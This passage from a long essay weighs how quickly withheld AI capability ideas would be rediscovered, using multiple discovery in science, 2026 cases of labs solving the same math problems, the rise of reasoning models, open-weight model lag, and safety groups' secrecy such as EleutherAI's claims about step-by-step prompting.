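Visible multiples may still be rare in AI, and Huang attributes this mainly to preprints, which are papers put online before peer review. In a field that relies on journals, two groups can work for a year without knowing of each other and then publish side by side. In AI, the slower group reads the faster group's preprint, cites it and presents its own work as a follow-up instead of a parallel discovery. Huang adds that topics change so quickly that one of two competing papers has often become the accepted source before both reach a conference, and that papers sometimes look alike only because they aim at the same benchmark.

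If Huang is right about preprints, the low count of multiples is almost no guide to how soon a withheld idea would reappear. Suppose an idea has a rediscovery rate of two a year. If the first finder posts a preprint after one month, there is a 15% chance that somebody else has the idea by then. If a journal takes a year to publish it, the chance is 86%. The field with preprints therefore produces less than a fifth as many visible multiples at the same rediscovery rate. If the first finder withholds the idea, there is no preprint to stop the others, and they continue until one of them succeeds. How soon that happens depends on how many people are working toward the idea, and a count of published pairs leaves most of them out.

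### People who came second

Surveying scientists catches some of the cases that never became a pair of papers. In 1974 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom published a survey of 1,718 academic scientists in the United States. Some 46% said that others had anticipated their work once or twice in their careers, and a further 16% said three times or more, so about six in ten reported being scooped at least once. The risk per project could be much lower, because a career contains many projects. If the typical respondent had finished twenty, a chance of about 5% per project would produce Hagstrom's total. The scientists also judged for themselves whether another paper contained their result, and people who have been scooped may see more overlap than an outsider would.

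The Protein Data Bank provides more objective evidence. Structural biologists deposit the molecular structures they work out there, usually before they publish. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein realised that these deposits record a project even if a rival publishes first, and that the similarity of two structures can be measured, so nobody has to judge whether two discoveries are the same. The 880 multiples that Li and colleagues took from the database for 1999 to 2017 are pairs or groups of similar structures. Hill and Stein also found that scooped teams were nearly as likely to publish as the winners, so fewer teams in this field stop after learning of a rival's discovery than Merton supposed, at least once they have a structure to deposit.

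However, protein researchers can agree on targets unusually easily, because everyone in the field knows which structures are still missing and what a solution would look like. AI has no such list of unfinished work, and an engineer who drops an idea after reading about it elsewhere leaves no record.

### Shannon and the transistor

People who think some ideas would stay hidden for a long time often point to Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, who published the theory of information in 1948. Shannon showed that every channel has a capacity, measured in bits per second, and that every source produces information at a rate in the same unit. If the rate is below the capacity, a suitable code can carry the messages with as few errors as one likes. Engineers had previously assumed that speech, pictures and telegraph signals each needed a channel designed for them.

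Those who regard Shannon's theory as a true singleton argue that nobody else was near the central idea, and that most engineers did not know there was a problem to solve. They also point out that telegraph operators had dealt with noise for a century by repeating messages or guessing at garbled words, but the first efficient error-correcting code came within a few years of Shannon's theory, from Richard Hamming, who shared an office with him.

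Sceptics reply that the timing had more to do with technology. Ralph Hartley, also of Bell Labs, had published a measure of information in 1928. Efficient codes became practical only with digital computers, which arrived in the 1940s, so few people before Shannon had any reason to look for them. Someone else might also have managed with a cruder code. Hamming's code protects four bits of data by sending seven. Sending the four bits twice, with one check bit for each copy, takes ten and also corrects any single error. The 30% saving matters little when equipment costs halve every two or three years.

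The claim that nobody else was close to Shannon's results is too strong. Shannon credited Norbert Wiener, William Tuller and H. Sullivan with independently developing formulas similar to his for the capacity of a channel with random noise. They did not have the general theorem that codes can approach this limit. So several people found the most useful formula, but probably only Shannon found the deepest result. We cannot know how long it would have taken someone else to find it, because Shannon published and everybody else stopped looking. Whitty also counts Shannon among the independent discoverers of a basic theorem about flows through networks. Two mathematicians had published that theorem in 1954, and Shannon and his colleagues remarked that engineers had long taken it for granted.

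The transistor came out of the same laboratory at about the same time, but another group soon invented it independently. AT&T badly wanted a replacement for the vacuum tube, and wartime work on radar had taught several groups how to purify the necessary materials. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built a working transistor at Bell Labs in December 1947. By the following summer Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, two German physicists working near Paris, had made much the same device without knowing about the first. If Bell Labs had never announced its invention, the transistor would have been delayed by only months.

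The transistor and Shannon's theorem differ in whether other people could already see the problem. Everyone in electronics knew that a replacement for the vacuum tube would be valuable, but the question Shannon answered became clear only once he had answered it. Most of the ideas that Conjecture's rules presume dangerous, such as techniques for training networks faster, are closer to the transistor, because the whole capabilities field is already working on the problems they solve. MIRI's more abstract work on the theory of reasoning might have contained something closer to Shannon's theorem.

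A published result can also suddenly bring other results within reach. Whitty calls such a result an "unlocking idea". Work on the gaps between prime numbers had been stuck for almost twenty years until three mathematicians made a breakthrough in 2005. In 2013, Yitang Zhang and James Maynard independently used it to go much further. If a withheld idea depends on a recent public result, others are therefore likely to find the idea sooner than the long lack of progress before that result would suggest.

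### When AI systems do the research

Whitty thought computerised proof would make simultaneous discovery rarer, because heavy machinery confines a subject to a few specialists, who coordinate their work. In October 2026, two companies' AI systems settled the same famous question, at most weeks apart judging by the published dates.

The question concerns *3-SAT*, the problem of deciding whether a set of switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. With n switches there are 2^n possible settings, so each additional switch doubles the number to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that a better method may slow this exponential growth but cannot eliminate it. Computer scientists relied on the hypothesis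 for 27 years.

Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* reports that OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) went online at 05:12 Universal Time the next day, which was still the evening of the 26th in California. But publication dates are a poor guide to when somebody had an idea. Anthropic says an internal version of its model Claude found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens (word fragments). OpenAI's proof must also have existed for some time before the announcement. According to 许's *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (2026), OpenAI first gave it to Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, who recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi to help. They found the first version unreadable and prepared a clearer one before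 anything became public.

Anthropic calls the two results independent and concurrent. By its own dating, its model had the algorithm ten days before OpenAI's announcement, which supports this. But OpenAI's outside experts had signed no confidentiality agreement, as 许 notes, so word could have spread before then. "No human input" rules out hints to the model during its search, but perhaps not a rumour that led somebody to give it this problem. The two algorithms also share some features. Both are deterministic (they make no random choices), and both count the solutions instead of just finding one. A leak might explain these similarities, but they could be explained just as well by both models having learned from the same literature. There is no evidence that either company copied the other, and the case is best treated as a probable multiple.

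Rumour played a part in another case a few weeks earlier. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the company had started the project after hearing that Anthropic's models had solved a major mathematical problem. OpenAI's agents reached their solution about 88 hours after the project began, with 10,000 of them working at once by the end, according to eNCA (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleged that rumours of their method had reached OpenAI before they could publish, Scientific American reported. Altman replied that the two approaches appear to be different.

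Even by OpenAI's account, this was not an independent discovery, because the company would not have started when it did without the rumour. That may worry someone keeping a secret more than a coincidence would. OpenAI says it needed to know only that a rival had succeeded at something, and that a few days of computing were then enough. A safety group that guards the details of an idea but lets people learn that it has one may gain very little time against a company with OpenAI's resources.

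Much smaller teams can now reach the same result at nearly the same time, too. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes how Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor in Los Angeles, heard the same unsolved question about quantum encryption at an institute in Berkeley. Ragavan, who had tried and failed to answer it a couple of years before, gave it to an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Sahai and his colleague Prabhanjan Ananth gave it to the same model through a different system. Both teams got a proof and submitted their papers three hours and 18 minutes apart, about two weeks after Ragavan started. Sahai and Ragavan had not seen each other's work, but it seems generous to call their papers two independent discoveries when the same model supplied the main ideas for both.

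These cases suggest that AI sharply raises the rediscovery rate for at least one kind of idea. If experts had a constant chance of refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and a 27-year wait was typical, the chance of a second refutation within three months of the first would be below 1%. Either one company's work prompted the other's, or something had changed that let both succeed, most obviously that both companies' models had become good enough. Laboratories with about equally capable models should often become able to solve the same problems at the same time.

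It is less clear how far this extends to capability ideas. All three questions had an exact statement that anyone could type in, and a proof that a reader or a program could check. Many capability ideas have neither. Somebody has to think of the question first, and testing an answer may take weeks on thousands of chips. The refutation also doesn't help build better AI, since Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every setting for any puzzle that fits in a computer's memory. These collisions also made the news because they were striking. 许 writes that AI companies have recently solved hundreds of mathematical problems, and nobody has counted how many of those a second company also solved.

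A researcher who got her idea from a commercial model can more easily judge the risk that someone else will find it too. Ananth told Scientific American that he had been preparing himself for a collision, because "everybody has access to it". If one good question to a public model produced the idea, how long it stays secret depends mainly on how soon someone else asks that question.

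## Why an idea can be known and still go unused

Suppose an engineer at a large AI company rediscovers an idea that a safety researcher is keeping private. The company can't start using it until the engineer interests someone who controls chips and staff. The researcher's silence may still delay that, because a paper from her might have persuaded the people who decide what to try.

### Deciding what to try

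In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first *reasoning model*, a language model that has learned to work through a problem at length before it answers. After the release, Thane Ruthenis, who writes about alignment on public forums, argued for secrecy on the grounds that a known idea can go unused. He was sure that almost any capability idea an alignment researcher might hide had already occurred, in some form, to somebody at each leading company, but he thought most such ideas were never pursued. The person who had the idea might have no say in the direction of research, and the people who did might not believe in it enough to give it part of a limited budget. A wrong choice is expensive, especially when an idea may work only at great scale, because testing it could spoil an enormous training run.

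Ruthenis argued that silence can be useful even when companies already know an idea, because its use depends on whether people discuss it widely enough to keep it fresh in the minds of leading researchers. One of the public arguments for the idea may convince them, or they may keep thinking about it until they find a version they are willing to try. Wide discussion also makes failure less embarrassing for a manager who orders a department to work on the idea, though Ruthenis thought this mattered less. He therefore advised against discussing possible capability insights at all.

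Leake similarly objected to drawing attention to half-known ideas, arguing that being "already out there" is a matter of degree, so if a ship has 85% sailed, nobody should help it to 87%. Conjecture had the same reason to hide its interest in published techniques.

An example with invented numbers shows how much attention could matter. Suppose the staff of each of five companies know the same 400 untested ideas, and each company can properly test ten a year. If the companies choose at random, a given idea has a 1 in 40 chance of being tested at each company each year, or about 1 in 8 across all five, so the average wait is eight years. If public enthusiasm doubles those chances, the average wait falls to four years. Keeping quiet about the idea would therefore delay its first test by four years on average, even though all five companies already know it.

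Gao agreed that ideas are plentiful, but he thought this meant that merely proposing one counts for little, and that knowledge of which ideas are correct is scarce. Researchers learn to ignore an idea unless strong evidence or a highly respected colleague supports it, because there are too many to follow up and everyone is busy promoting their own agenda. Chan added that almost no capabilities researcher will listen to someone who has no experiments. He said that in the history of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, some of the most useful tricks worked for reasons other than those their inventors gave, and many brilliant ideas turned out to be basically useless. A reader can't easily tell whether a new proposal will turn out to be useful.

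On this view, a forum post by an unknown researcher doesn't double an idea's chances. If it raises them by 1%, keeping the idea private gains about a month, rather than the four years it would gain if the post doubled them.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, wrote that if AI still needs some fundamental change of approach, somebody has probably already proposed the right one. In his view, it hasn't caught on because nobody has shown that it works, or because it sounds implausible or confusing. One more stranger proposing it would change nothing, but it might be different if the person is a leader of the field giving a keynote at a major conference, controls research funding, explains things unusually well, or publishes code that anyone can run immediately. The delay caused by keeping an idea private can therefore depend heavily on who is withholding it.

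Byrnes's point also suggests that a safety researcher should be most careful with experimental results. These could spare a company much of the cost and risk of testing an idea itself, whereas an untested idea offers little more than an argument, and companies hear plenty of those. Even small experiments may be enough to persuade a company to invest. According to TubeGraph, a site that summarises podcasts, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown advises academics to look for methods that keep improving with more data and computing power instead of competing with companies on results, because companies will invest in trying such methods at scale.

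Companies with a fixed budget must drop one idea to make room for another, so talking about an idea speeds up AI only to the extent that it is better than the one it displaces. Enthusiasm for a bad idea slows the field down. Some important ideas also can't be demonstrated alone. Byrnes compared them to rocket parts in a world that has only aeroplanes. Early rockets would be far worse than the best aeroplanes, and for a long time they would not fly at all because components such as fuel would be missing, but each component would still be real progress. He thought the riskiest AI work in the world might be that of obscure brain theorists whose models do nothing impressive yet. Gao and Chan's test would miss such work. Companies would ignore it too for now, but if it were published, anyone could use it once the other components existed.

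### How reasoning models arrived

The ideas that reasoning models combine were public well before anyone built one. By 2022, researchers knew that a language model could be made to think step by step and that it could do better by using more computing power on each answer. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) give the example of Minerva, a model that Google trained for mathematics. Its score on a set of competition problems rose from 33.6% to 50.3% when it tried each problem many times and its developers took the most common answer. But the gain levelled off before 100 attempts with this method.

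Some people at OpenAI were already looking for a general way for language models to reason, and some safety researchers say they had the idea early too. Brown described OpenAI's work in a Latent Space podcast interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025). In his earlier work on programs that play poker and other games, he had found that letting them think before acting helped as much as making the model a thousand to a hundred thousand times larger. In late 2021 he told Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that advanced AI was a long way off because language models had no general way of reasoning and finding one would take a long time. Sutskever agreed that they needed one but thought it might not be so hard. Brown did not know that Sutskever and others at OpenAI had already been working on it, with some success.

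Brown became convinced in October or November 2023, when OpenAI had what he called "very conclusive signs of life". Even then, his colleagues disagreed about how much the results mattered and whether the method would work on other kinds of problems. OpenAI was short of computing power, so any chips that went to reasoning had to come from another project, and Brown remembered the choice as controversial. OpenAI faced the bottleneck Ruthenis described even though it was the one company that already had the evidence. It still decided to invest heavily. Its reasoning team eventually grew from a dozen people to more than 300, according to the notes to Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), an interview with Ashvin Nair, a former member of the team.

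Outsiders heard rumours of the work behind OpenAI's o1 almost at once. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* traces the release back to a first leak in November 2023 about a project called Q*, which later rumours called Strawberry. No competitor released a comparable model in the following ten months. In 2026, by contrast, a rumour of Anthropic's success was enough to start OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. The Q* rumour was probably much harder to act on, because it left unclear what OpenAI had done and whether it mattered, and following it up meant choosing a method and paying for large training runs.

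OpenAI announced o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. The company showed that the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising with more computing power, both in training and when answering, but did not explain the method. Months later, outsiders were still guessing how o1 worked, and *o1 a technical primer* explored four hypotheses. Competitors therefore had proof that the method worked and a few hints about what it was.

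The first rival came from China in less than eleven weeks. DeepSeek, a company that releases its models for anyone to download, previewed a reasoning model in November. A commenter on *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding* (2024) warned that such challengers often disappoint in practice, that OpenAI's full o1 was already much better than the preview, and that nobody knew whether the two companies were using the same algorithm. DeepSeek removed most of these doubts on 20 January 2025 by releasing R1, which rivalled o1. According to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, R1 came with its code, its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and a paper on how DeepSeek had trained it.

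Within days another Chinese company, Moonshot, described a model called Kimi k1.5 that matched o1 on several tests. Its researchers wrote that earlier published attempts to train language models in this way had not produced competitive results. They also reported that they did not use several complicated techniques, including a kind of tree search that game-playing programs use to look many moves ahead. DeepSeek's method was similarly simple. The two teams had arrived at much the same method at almost the same time, four months after OpenAI had shown that some method worked.

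People at OpenAI differed in emphasis about how independent DeepSeek's work was. Mark Chen, a research leader there, congratulated DeepSeek on having independently found some of the core ideas that led to o1. International Intrigue's *Did China just dethrone OpenAI* quotes an earlier remark by Altman about such competition in general, that "it is (relatively) easy to copy something that you know works" and extremely hard to do something new and risky. Both statements can be true, because DeepSeek could have worked out the method alone and still have learned from OpenAI that the search was worth funding. Chen could compare DeepSeek's paper with OpenAI's work, but he had no way of knowing whether DeepSeek would have made the same effort if o1 had never appeared.

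### What the demonstration was worth

Brown told a story that comes close to separating the effect of knowing an idea from the effect of seeing it demonstrated. Someone who knew about OpenAI's new method left for a competitor before OpenAI announced o1, thinking that OpenAI was making too much of the method. When o1 came out, the new colleagues immediately saw that it was a big deal and turned their whole research agenda towards it. The newcomer began to agree only after they did. If the story is accurate, someone who knew of the discovery worked at a rival company for some time, but the discovery changed nothing there until the public release.

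The story is second-hand, and it makes OpenAI's judgment look good. The former employee also had a duty of confidentiality, so the new colleagues may not have known. But confidentiality can't explain why the former employee had been unimpressed. The case fits Gao's claim that the valuable thing is knowing which ideas are correct. It also extends his claim, since even somebody who had been close to the evidence misjudged it.

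The dates support the same conclusion. OpenAI took about ten months to get from convincing internal results to a public model, and DeepSeek released R1 130 days later. Either OpenAI's demonstration saved DeepSeek most of the work, or DeepSeek had started before the model was public.

DeepSeek had probably started on the work behind R1 before o1-preview came out, since it had published the training algorithm, GRPO, seven months earlier, in February 2024. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times, scores each answer, and adjusts the model to make answers like the better-than-average ones more likely. The Stanford slides describe R1-Zero, the first version of R1 that DeepSeek trained, as a scaled-up use of GRPO. R1-Zero answered each question 16 times, and its answers became longer and more accurate as training went on. After publishing GRPO, DeepSeek still had to run it at scale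 on a good enough model. o1 may have prompted DeepSeek to do that, or DeepSeek may have been planning to do it anyway, and we can't tell which from the dates alone.

DeepSeek may also have found the decision easier than other companies would. According to UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, mostly hired recent graduates and let them use plenty of computing power for unorthodox projects, whereas teams at established Chinese internet companies often compete for resources. If a few companies work like this, a neglected idea can get its first test with less public enthusiasm, which weakens Ruthenis's argument for silence.

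Reasoning models may instead have needed better language models than were available earlier. Brown thought they could have come somewhat earlier, but that the method would have improved GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, very little. The hosts of Latent Space suggest that it needed a model as good as GPT-4, though nobody has tested this. DeepSeek had nothing close to GPT-4 until it released V3 in December 2024. R1, which followed a month later, is V3 with added training in reasoning, as Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* explains. If this explanation is right, R1 would have come out in January 2025 even if OpenAI had kept o1 private.

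This probably explains part of the timing, but not DeepSeek's preview in November, which ran on a smaller and different base model. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic, which released a language model about as good as GPT-4 in March 2024, didn't release its first reasoning model until February 2025. Anthropic may have had other reasons to wait, and companies don't announce everything they are working on. Still, at least one company besides OpenAI had a strong enough starting point for at least half a year before o1 appeared.

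DeepSeek might also have trained R1 on answers from OpenAI's models, and so copied some of the result without rediscovering the method. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that he couldn't completely rule this out. He added that other groups had since repeated DeepSeek's training, and their results suggested that the recipe is probably good enough without OpenAI's answers.

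Once DeepSeek had published the model and the method, competitors could move even faster. One observer in Fortune's *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open source* (2025) said he would be shocked if American companies had not already used the techniques in the few days since the previous Friday. He was guessing, and OpenAI already had a reasoning model, so his remark doesn't show how long a company without one would need.

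These events suggest that news of a working system spurred competitors more than the general idea did, since the idea had circulated for two years without producing a public model. The size of the difference is uncertain because language models were improving throughout. The news also came from a famous company with a product on sale. A safety researcher's small experiment would influence competitors less, so withholding it would probably gain less time than OpenAI could have gained by withholding o1.

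### How long a demonstrated lead lasts

Anyone can download and run an *open-weight* model, but the best AI companies mostly keep their weights private. The time open-weight models take to match these companies' public releases gives a rough idea of how soon competitors catch up.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the day on which each major open-weight model became available and looked for the first day on which a publicly available private model had scored at least as well. The difference is the lag:

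| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag on the day the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

The lag grows until the next open-weight model appears. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

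Other methods mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average at four months since January 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for the same group, found a lag of six to seven months on cybersecurity tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, on purpose or not, so the longer figure may be more accurate. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a range of 6 to 18 months over the whole history of open models.

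Most of these estimates are months rather than years. But they measure from a model's release, and as Raschka notes, the company may have reached the same level earlier in private. For reasoning models, about 14 months passed between OpenAI's convincing results and R1, but Raschka's method counts only the last 130 days. A safety researcher who tells nobody about her idea releases no model for competitors to match, so the time before o1 is a better comparison for her than the time after it.

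The lag also reflects differences in computing power. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, where most of the leading open-weight models come from, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the computing power used for training grows fourfold a year, a company with a seventh as much as its rival, which is roughly the national ratio, is about 17 months behind for that reason alone. In performance, Chinese companies are much less than 17 months behind. National totals are a crude guide to how much computing power one company can use on one model, but the comparison suggests that these companies either have good methods of their own or learn a lot from American models. Ergo complicates this, because Amazon has plenty of chips and its model still trails Moonshot's.

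People disagree about how much followers learn by copying. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale, and both have strengthened their defences. Chinese models then had two quiet months, which many people took as a sign that the accusations were true. In late October 2026, Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro. The Chinese opinion column *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) calls it the most direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend on distillation. Moonshot credits the success of the earlier K3 to original changes in the model's design. The launch of K3.1 Pro shows that progress continued after the defences were strengthened, but it doesn't show that the defences worked or that Moonshot had no use for answers collected earlier.

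However much of the catching up is due to copying, the lag is a poor measure of how long an idea stays secret. A company that trains on a rival's answers can match much of its performance without learning how the rival achieved it. A company can also reach the same score with different ideas. In both cases the leader's advantage is gone after a few months, but the idea behind it may stay secret for much longer.

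## What the safety community withheld and what it published

Safety researchers who withheld an idea could provide useful evidence by saying what it was, when they had it and when someone else published it, but hardly any have. The easiest such claim to check comes from EleutherAI, and dated records contradict part of it. Ideas that safety researchers published are easier to trace because other people cite them, but it is still hard to tell how much sooner capabilities advances came as a result.

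### Step-by-step prompting

Connor Leahy helped start EleutherAI, a volunteer group that formed online in July 2020 to build open versions of large language models, and he later co-founded Conjecture. In a 2022 interview he said that EleutherAI had made at least two capability advances "ahead of anyone else in the world" and had kept them secret. One was chain-of-thought (step-by-step) prompting, which Google's researchers made famous early in 2022. Leahy said that EleutherAI later published the idea, and that he believed he had shown a draft to Yudkowsky. He did not say when EleutherAI first had the idea.

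Other people had already made the idea public by the time EleutherAI was a few weeks old. Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* dates the discovery to July 2020 and credits early users of GPT-3, some of whom reached the model through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. They noticed that GPT-3 failed at simple multiplication but could often do it if the user set up a dialogue in which a character worked through the calculation. Enthusiasts discussed this widely. Gwern, who wrote about it at the time, lists EleutherAI among several groups that rediscovered the trick.

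A forum post from that summer, *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, describes getting GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by recursion, repeatedly reducing the task to a smaller version of itself. The poster called the idea unoriginal and thought any patient person could reproduce the result in an hour. Leahy may have meant that EleutherAI was the first to test the trick properly or to see how much it mattered, but EleutherAI's silence can't have kept the idea from the public.

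He was probably referring to a blog post in which EleutherAI tested whether GPT-3 could solve hard problems by splitting them into easy steps. MIRI linked to this work in late November 2021, so it came out at least two months before Google's paper. EleutherAI's volunteers gave GPT-3 nested arithmetic problems such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9, along with ten solved examples. GPT-3 solved 15% of the easiest problems when the examples showed only the answers and 66% when they showed every step. When blanks of the same length replaced the steps, so that the model did as much computing before it answered, it solved only 14%, which suggests that the improvement came from the written steps themselves.

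But the trick helped only in limited cases on the models of that time. With three levels of nesting, GPT-3's score rose only from 2% to 17%, and nearly half of its solutions were malformed, often because of unbalanced brackets. On a set of multiple-choice word problems, it never scored above 22%, compared with 20% for guessing.

Gwern offers an explanation for such failures. If a model gets each step right with probability P, it gets n steps right with probability P^n. A model that is 90% reliable on each step completes five steps correctly 59% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable does so 95% of the time. Working in steps therefore helps mainly once a model makes few mistakes on each step. By 2022 Google had such a model, PaLM, and step-by-step prompting raised its score on school-level word problems from 18% to 57%. EleutherAI had used a different set of word problems, which it found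 noisy, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that the idea was much less useful in 2020 than in 2022.

Around 18 months passed between the first public discussions and Google's paper. Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, counts 19 months from the GPT-3 paper and takes the gap as a warning that a released model can be much more capable than anybody thought. People disagree about whether the gap also slowed AI down. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 forum post, argues that it slowed AI drastically. According to the post, few people outside a small circle around AI Dungeon knew the trick for a few years, and once it became widely known, companies began training their models to reason in steps.

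One reader replied that step-by-step prompting became popular at about the time models became good enough to benefit from it. The reader said that people inside the large companies had discussed it many times, and that anyone who wanted an AI to do mathematics would try it. The reader thought the delay had almost no effect on when advanced AI would arrive, and that any effect came through investment. The post's defenders answered that investment was the problem, because more impressive models attract customers and money sooner, and these bring further progress.

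The reader seems to be right about the period before 2022. EleutherAI's weak results with word problems show that even someone who took the trick seriously in 2021 could not do much with GPT-3. But the reader also doubted that training models to reason in steps had brought any significant gain, and that has turned out to be wrong. Gwern reports that such training had become standard by 2023 and produced large gains, and reasoning models later took it much further. So the idea was extremely valuable, but by the time companies could use it, many people knew about it. If EleutherAI had campaigned for it in the summer of 2020, general interest could have come at most 18 months earlier, and useful results probably much less than that.

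### Claims that name no idea

Leahy never said what the second advance was, so outsiders can't tell whether others have since published it. He later wrote that EleutherAI had delayed releasing several discoveries or never released them, again without naming them. He also expected Conjecture to come upon such ideas. He said a researcher there might be trying to make a network easier to interpret and suddenly find that it had become five times more efficient, but he gave no example of this happening.

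MIRI's researchers claimed less for their private ideas than some outsiders supposed. In a 2023 discussion of MIRI's confidentiality rules, Soares wrote that he might have ideas that could speed up capabilities if he put his mind to it. He distinguished this from being confident that any particular idea works, since most don't. He was withholding guesses rather than working inventions, and he could not have said how many of them were worth rediscovering.

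Leahy also said he had heard that DeepMind's safety teams wanted to keep the *Chinchilla* result private and met a lot of resistance from capabilities researchers who wanted to publish. The paper, which came out in March 2022, showed that developers had been making their language models too large and training them on too little text. Chinchilla, with 70 billion adjustable numbers, or *parameters*, outperformed a DeepMind model four times its size trained with the same amount of computing power. The result came from training and comparing a few hundred models of different sizes, which any large company could have done. If the story is true, DeepMind gave up an unusually good chance to learn how long such a result stays secret.

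| Who withheld it, or wanted to | Idea | When they had it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, according to Leahy | Step-by-step prompting | 2020 or 2021 | July 2020, through users of GPT-3 |
| EleutherAI, according to Leahy | A second advance | Not stated | Unknown, as he did not name it |
| Soares | Several ideas that might not work | By 2023 | Unknown, as he did not name them |
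| DeepMind's safety teams, according to Leahy | How to balance a model's size and its training text | By early 2022 | March 2022, through DeepMind itself |

None of these cases shows how much time passed between a private discovery and somebody else's publication of the same idea. The draft Leahy believed he had shown Yudkowsky might provide a date for step-by-step prompting, but it could hardly show that EleutherAI was first. Even if more people came forward, their claims would be weak evidence, because people remember the ideas that turned out to be right.

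### Ideas that were already in the literature

Millidge, who has seen secrecy rules at work in the safety community, reports that many supposed secrets had already been published. He often heard people describe their idea as extremely dangerous and likely to advance capabilities substantially. When they later told him the idea, he recognised it from machine learning literature that was several years old. The published evidence that it worked was usually very mixed, which explained why few people used it and why the person who proposed it had never heard of it.

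He thinks secrecy causes this mistake. Searching the literature properly is tedious, and a researcher who has decided not to pursue an idea has little reason to do it. She also can't ask an expert whether anyone has tried it. Even a proper search could miss earlier attempts, because journals and conferences seldom accept papers reporting that an idea failed. Several doctoral students may have tried an idea that looks new, got nowhere and moved on without leaving a record.

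Withholding an idea that has already been published hides nothing from anyone who reads the right paper. In the models above, the secret's remaining life is zero from the start, but the group withholding it can't see the mistake from the inside. A group that has kept ten ideas private for two years without noticing a rediscovery may conclude that its secrets last a long time, even though other people had published several of them before the group began withholding them.

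Millidge gives no count or examples, and he could judge only the ideas people told him. Someone with a powerful idea might have told nobody, so his sample probably contains too many weak ones. He is also arguing against secrecy rules, though he accepts exceptions, such as a new technique that makes training a hundred times faster. Even so, his account fits the one case that outsiders can check. EleutherAI thought step-by-step prompting was a secret, but people had been discussing it publicly since July 2020.

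That case also shows that his account may mislead, because an idea with mixed results in the literature may still work well with better models. EleutherAI itself got mixed results with step-by-step prompting shortly before Google got excellent ones. So someone who draws attention to a neglected paper at the right moment could still speed up AI progress, as Leake and Ruthenis feared, without discovering anything.

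### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic withheld a working system rather than an idea. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than offer it to the public, partly because it did not want to speed up AI development with an impressive demonstration. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and what was already public had become smaller.

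The ideas behind Claude were public at the time. In April 2022 Anthropic published a long paper on how it had trained a helpful and harmless assistant, and it released data from people's comparisons of the assistant's answers. Rivals could read how to build such a system half a year before ChatGPT, but very few people outside Anthropic could talk to one, and the chatbot boom began only when the public could.

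If Anthropic had released Claude in, say, August 2022, the boom might have begun about three months earlier. Holding Claude back after August therefore delayed the boom by roughly three months at most, because OpenAI would have released ChatGPT that November anyway. It may not have delayed the boom at all, since ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI, which had released it for free with little publicity, and a similar product from a less well-known company might have attracted little notice.

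Anthropic's restraint did not remove the pressure on its rivals. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had hurried ChatGPT out because they worried that other companies would release chatbots first. A company that holds back a finished product can't prevent competitors from guessing that it exists, and the delay lasts only until one of them releases its own.

### MIRI's visible thoughts

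MIRI published a capability idea three years after it adopted its nondisclosure rule. In November 2021 it announced that it would pay for long text-adventure stories whose writers also recorded the thinking behind each passage. Researchers could then train a model on the stories to show its thoughts along with its output, which might make the model easier to understand and control. Soares wrote in the announcement that he found it plausible this training would also advance capabilities. An EleutherAI researcher offered to train the models for free.

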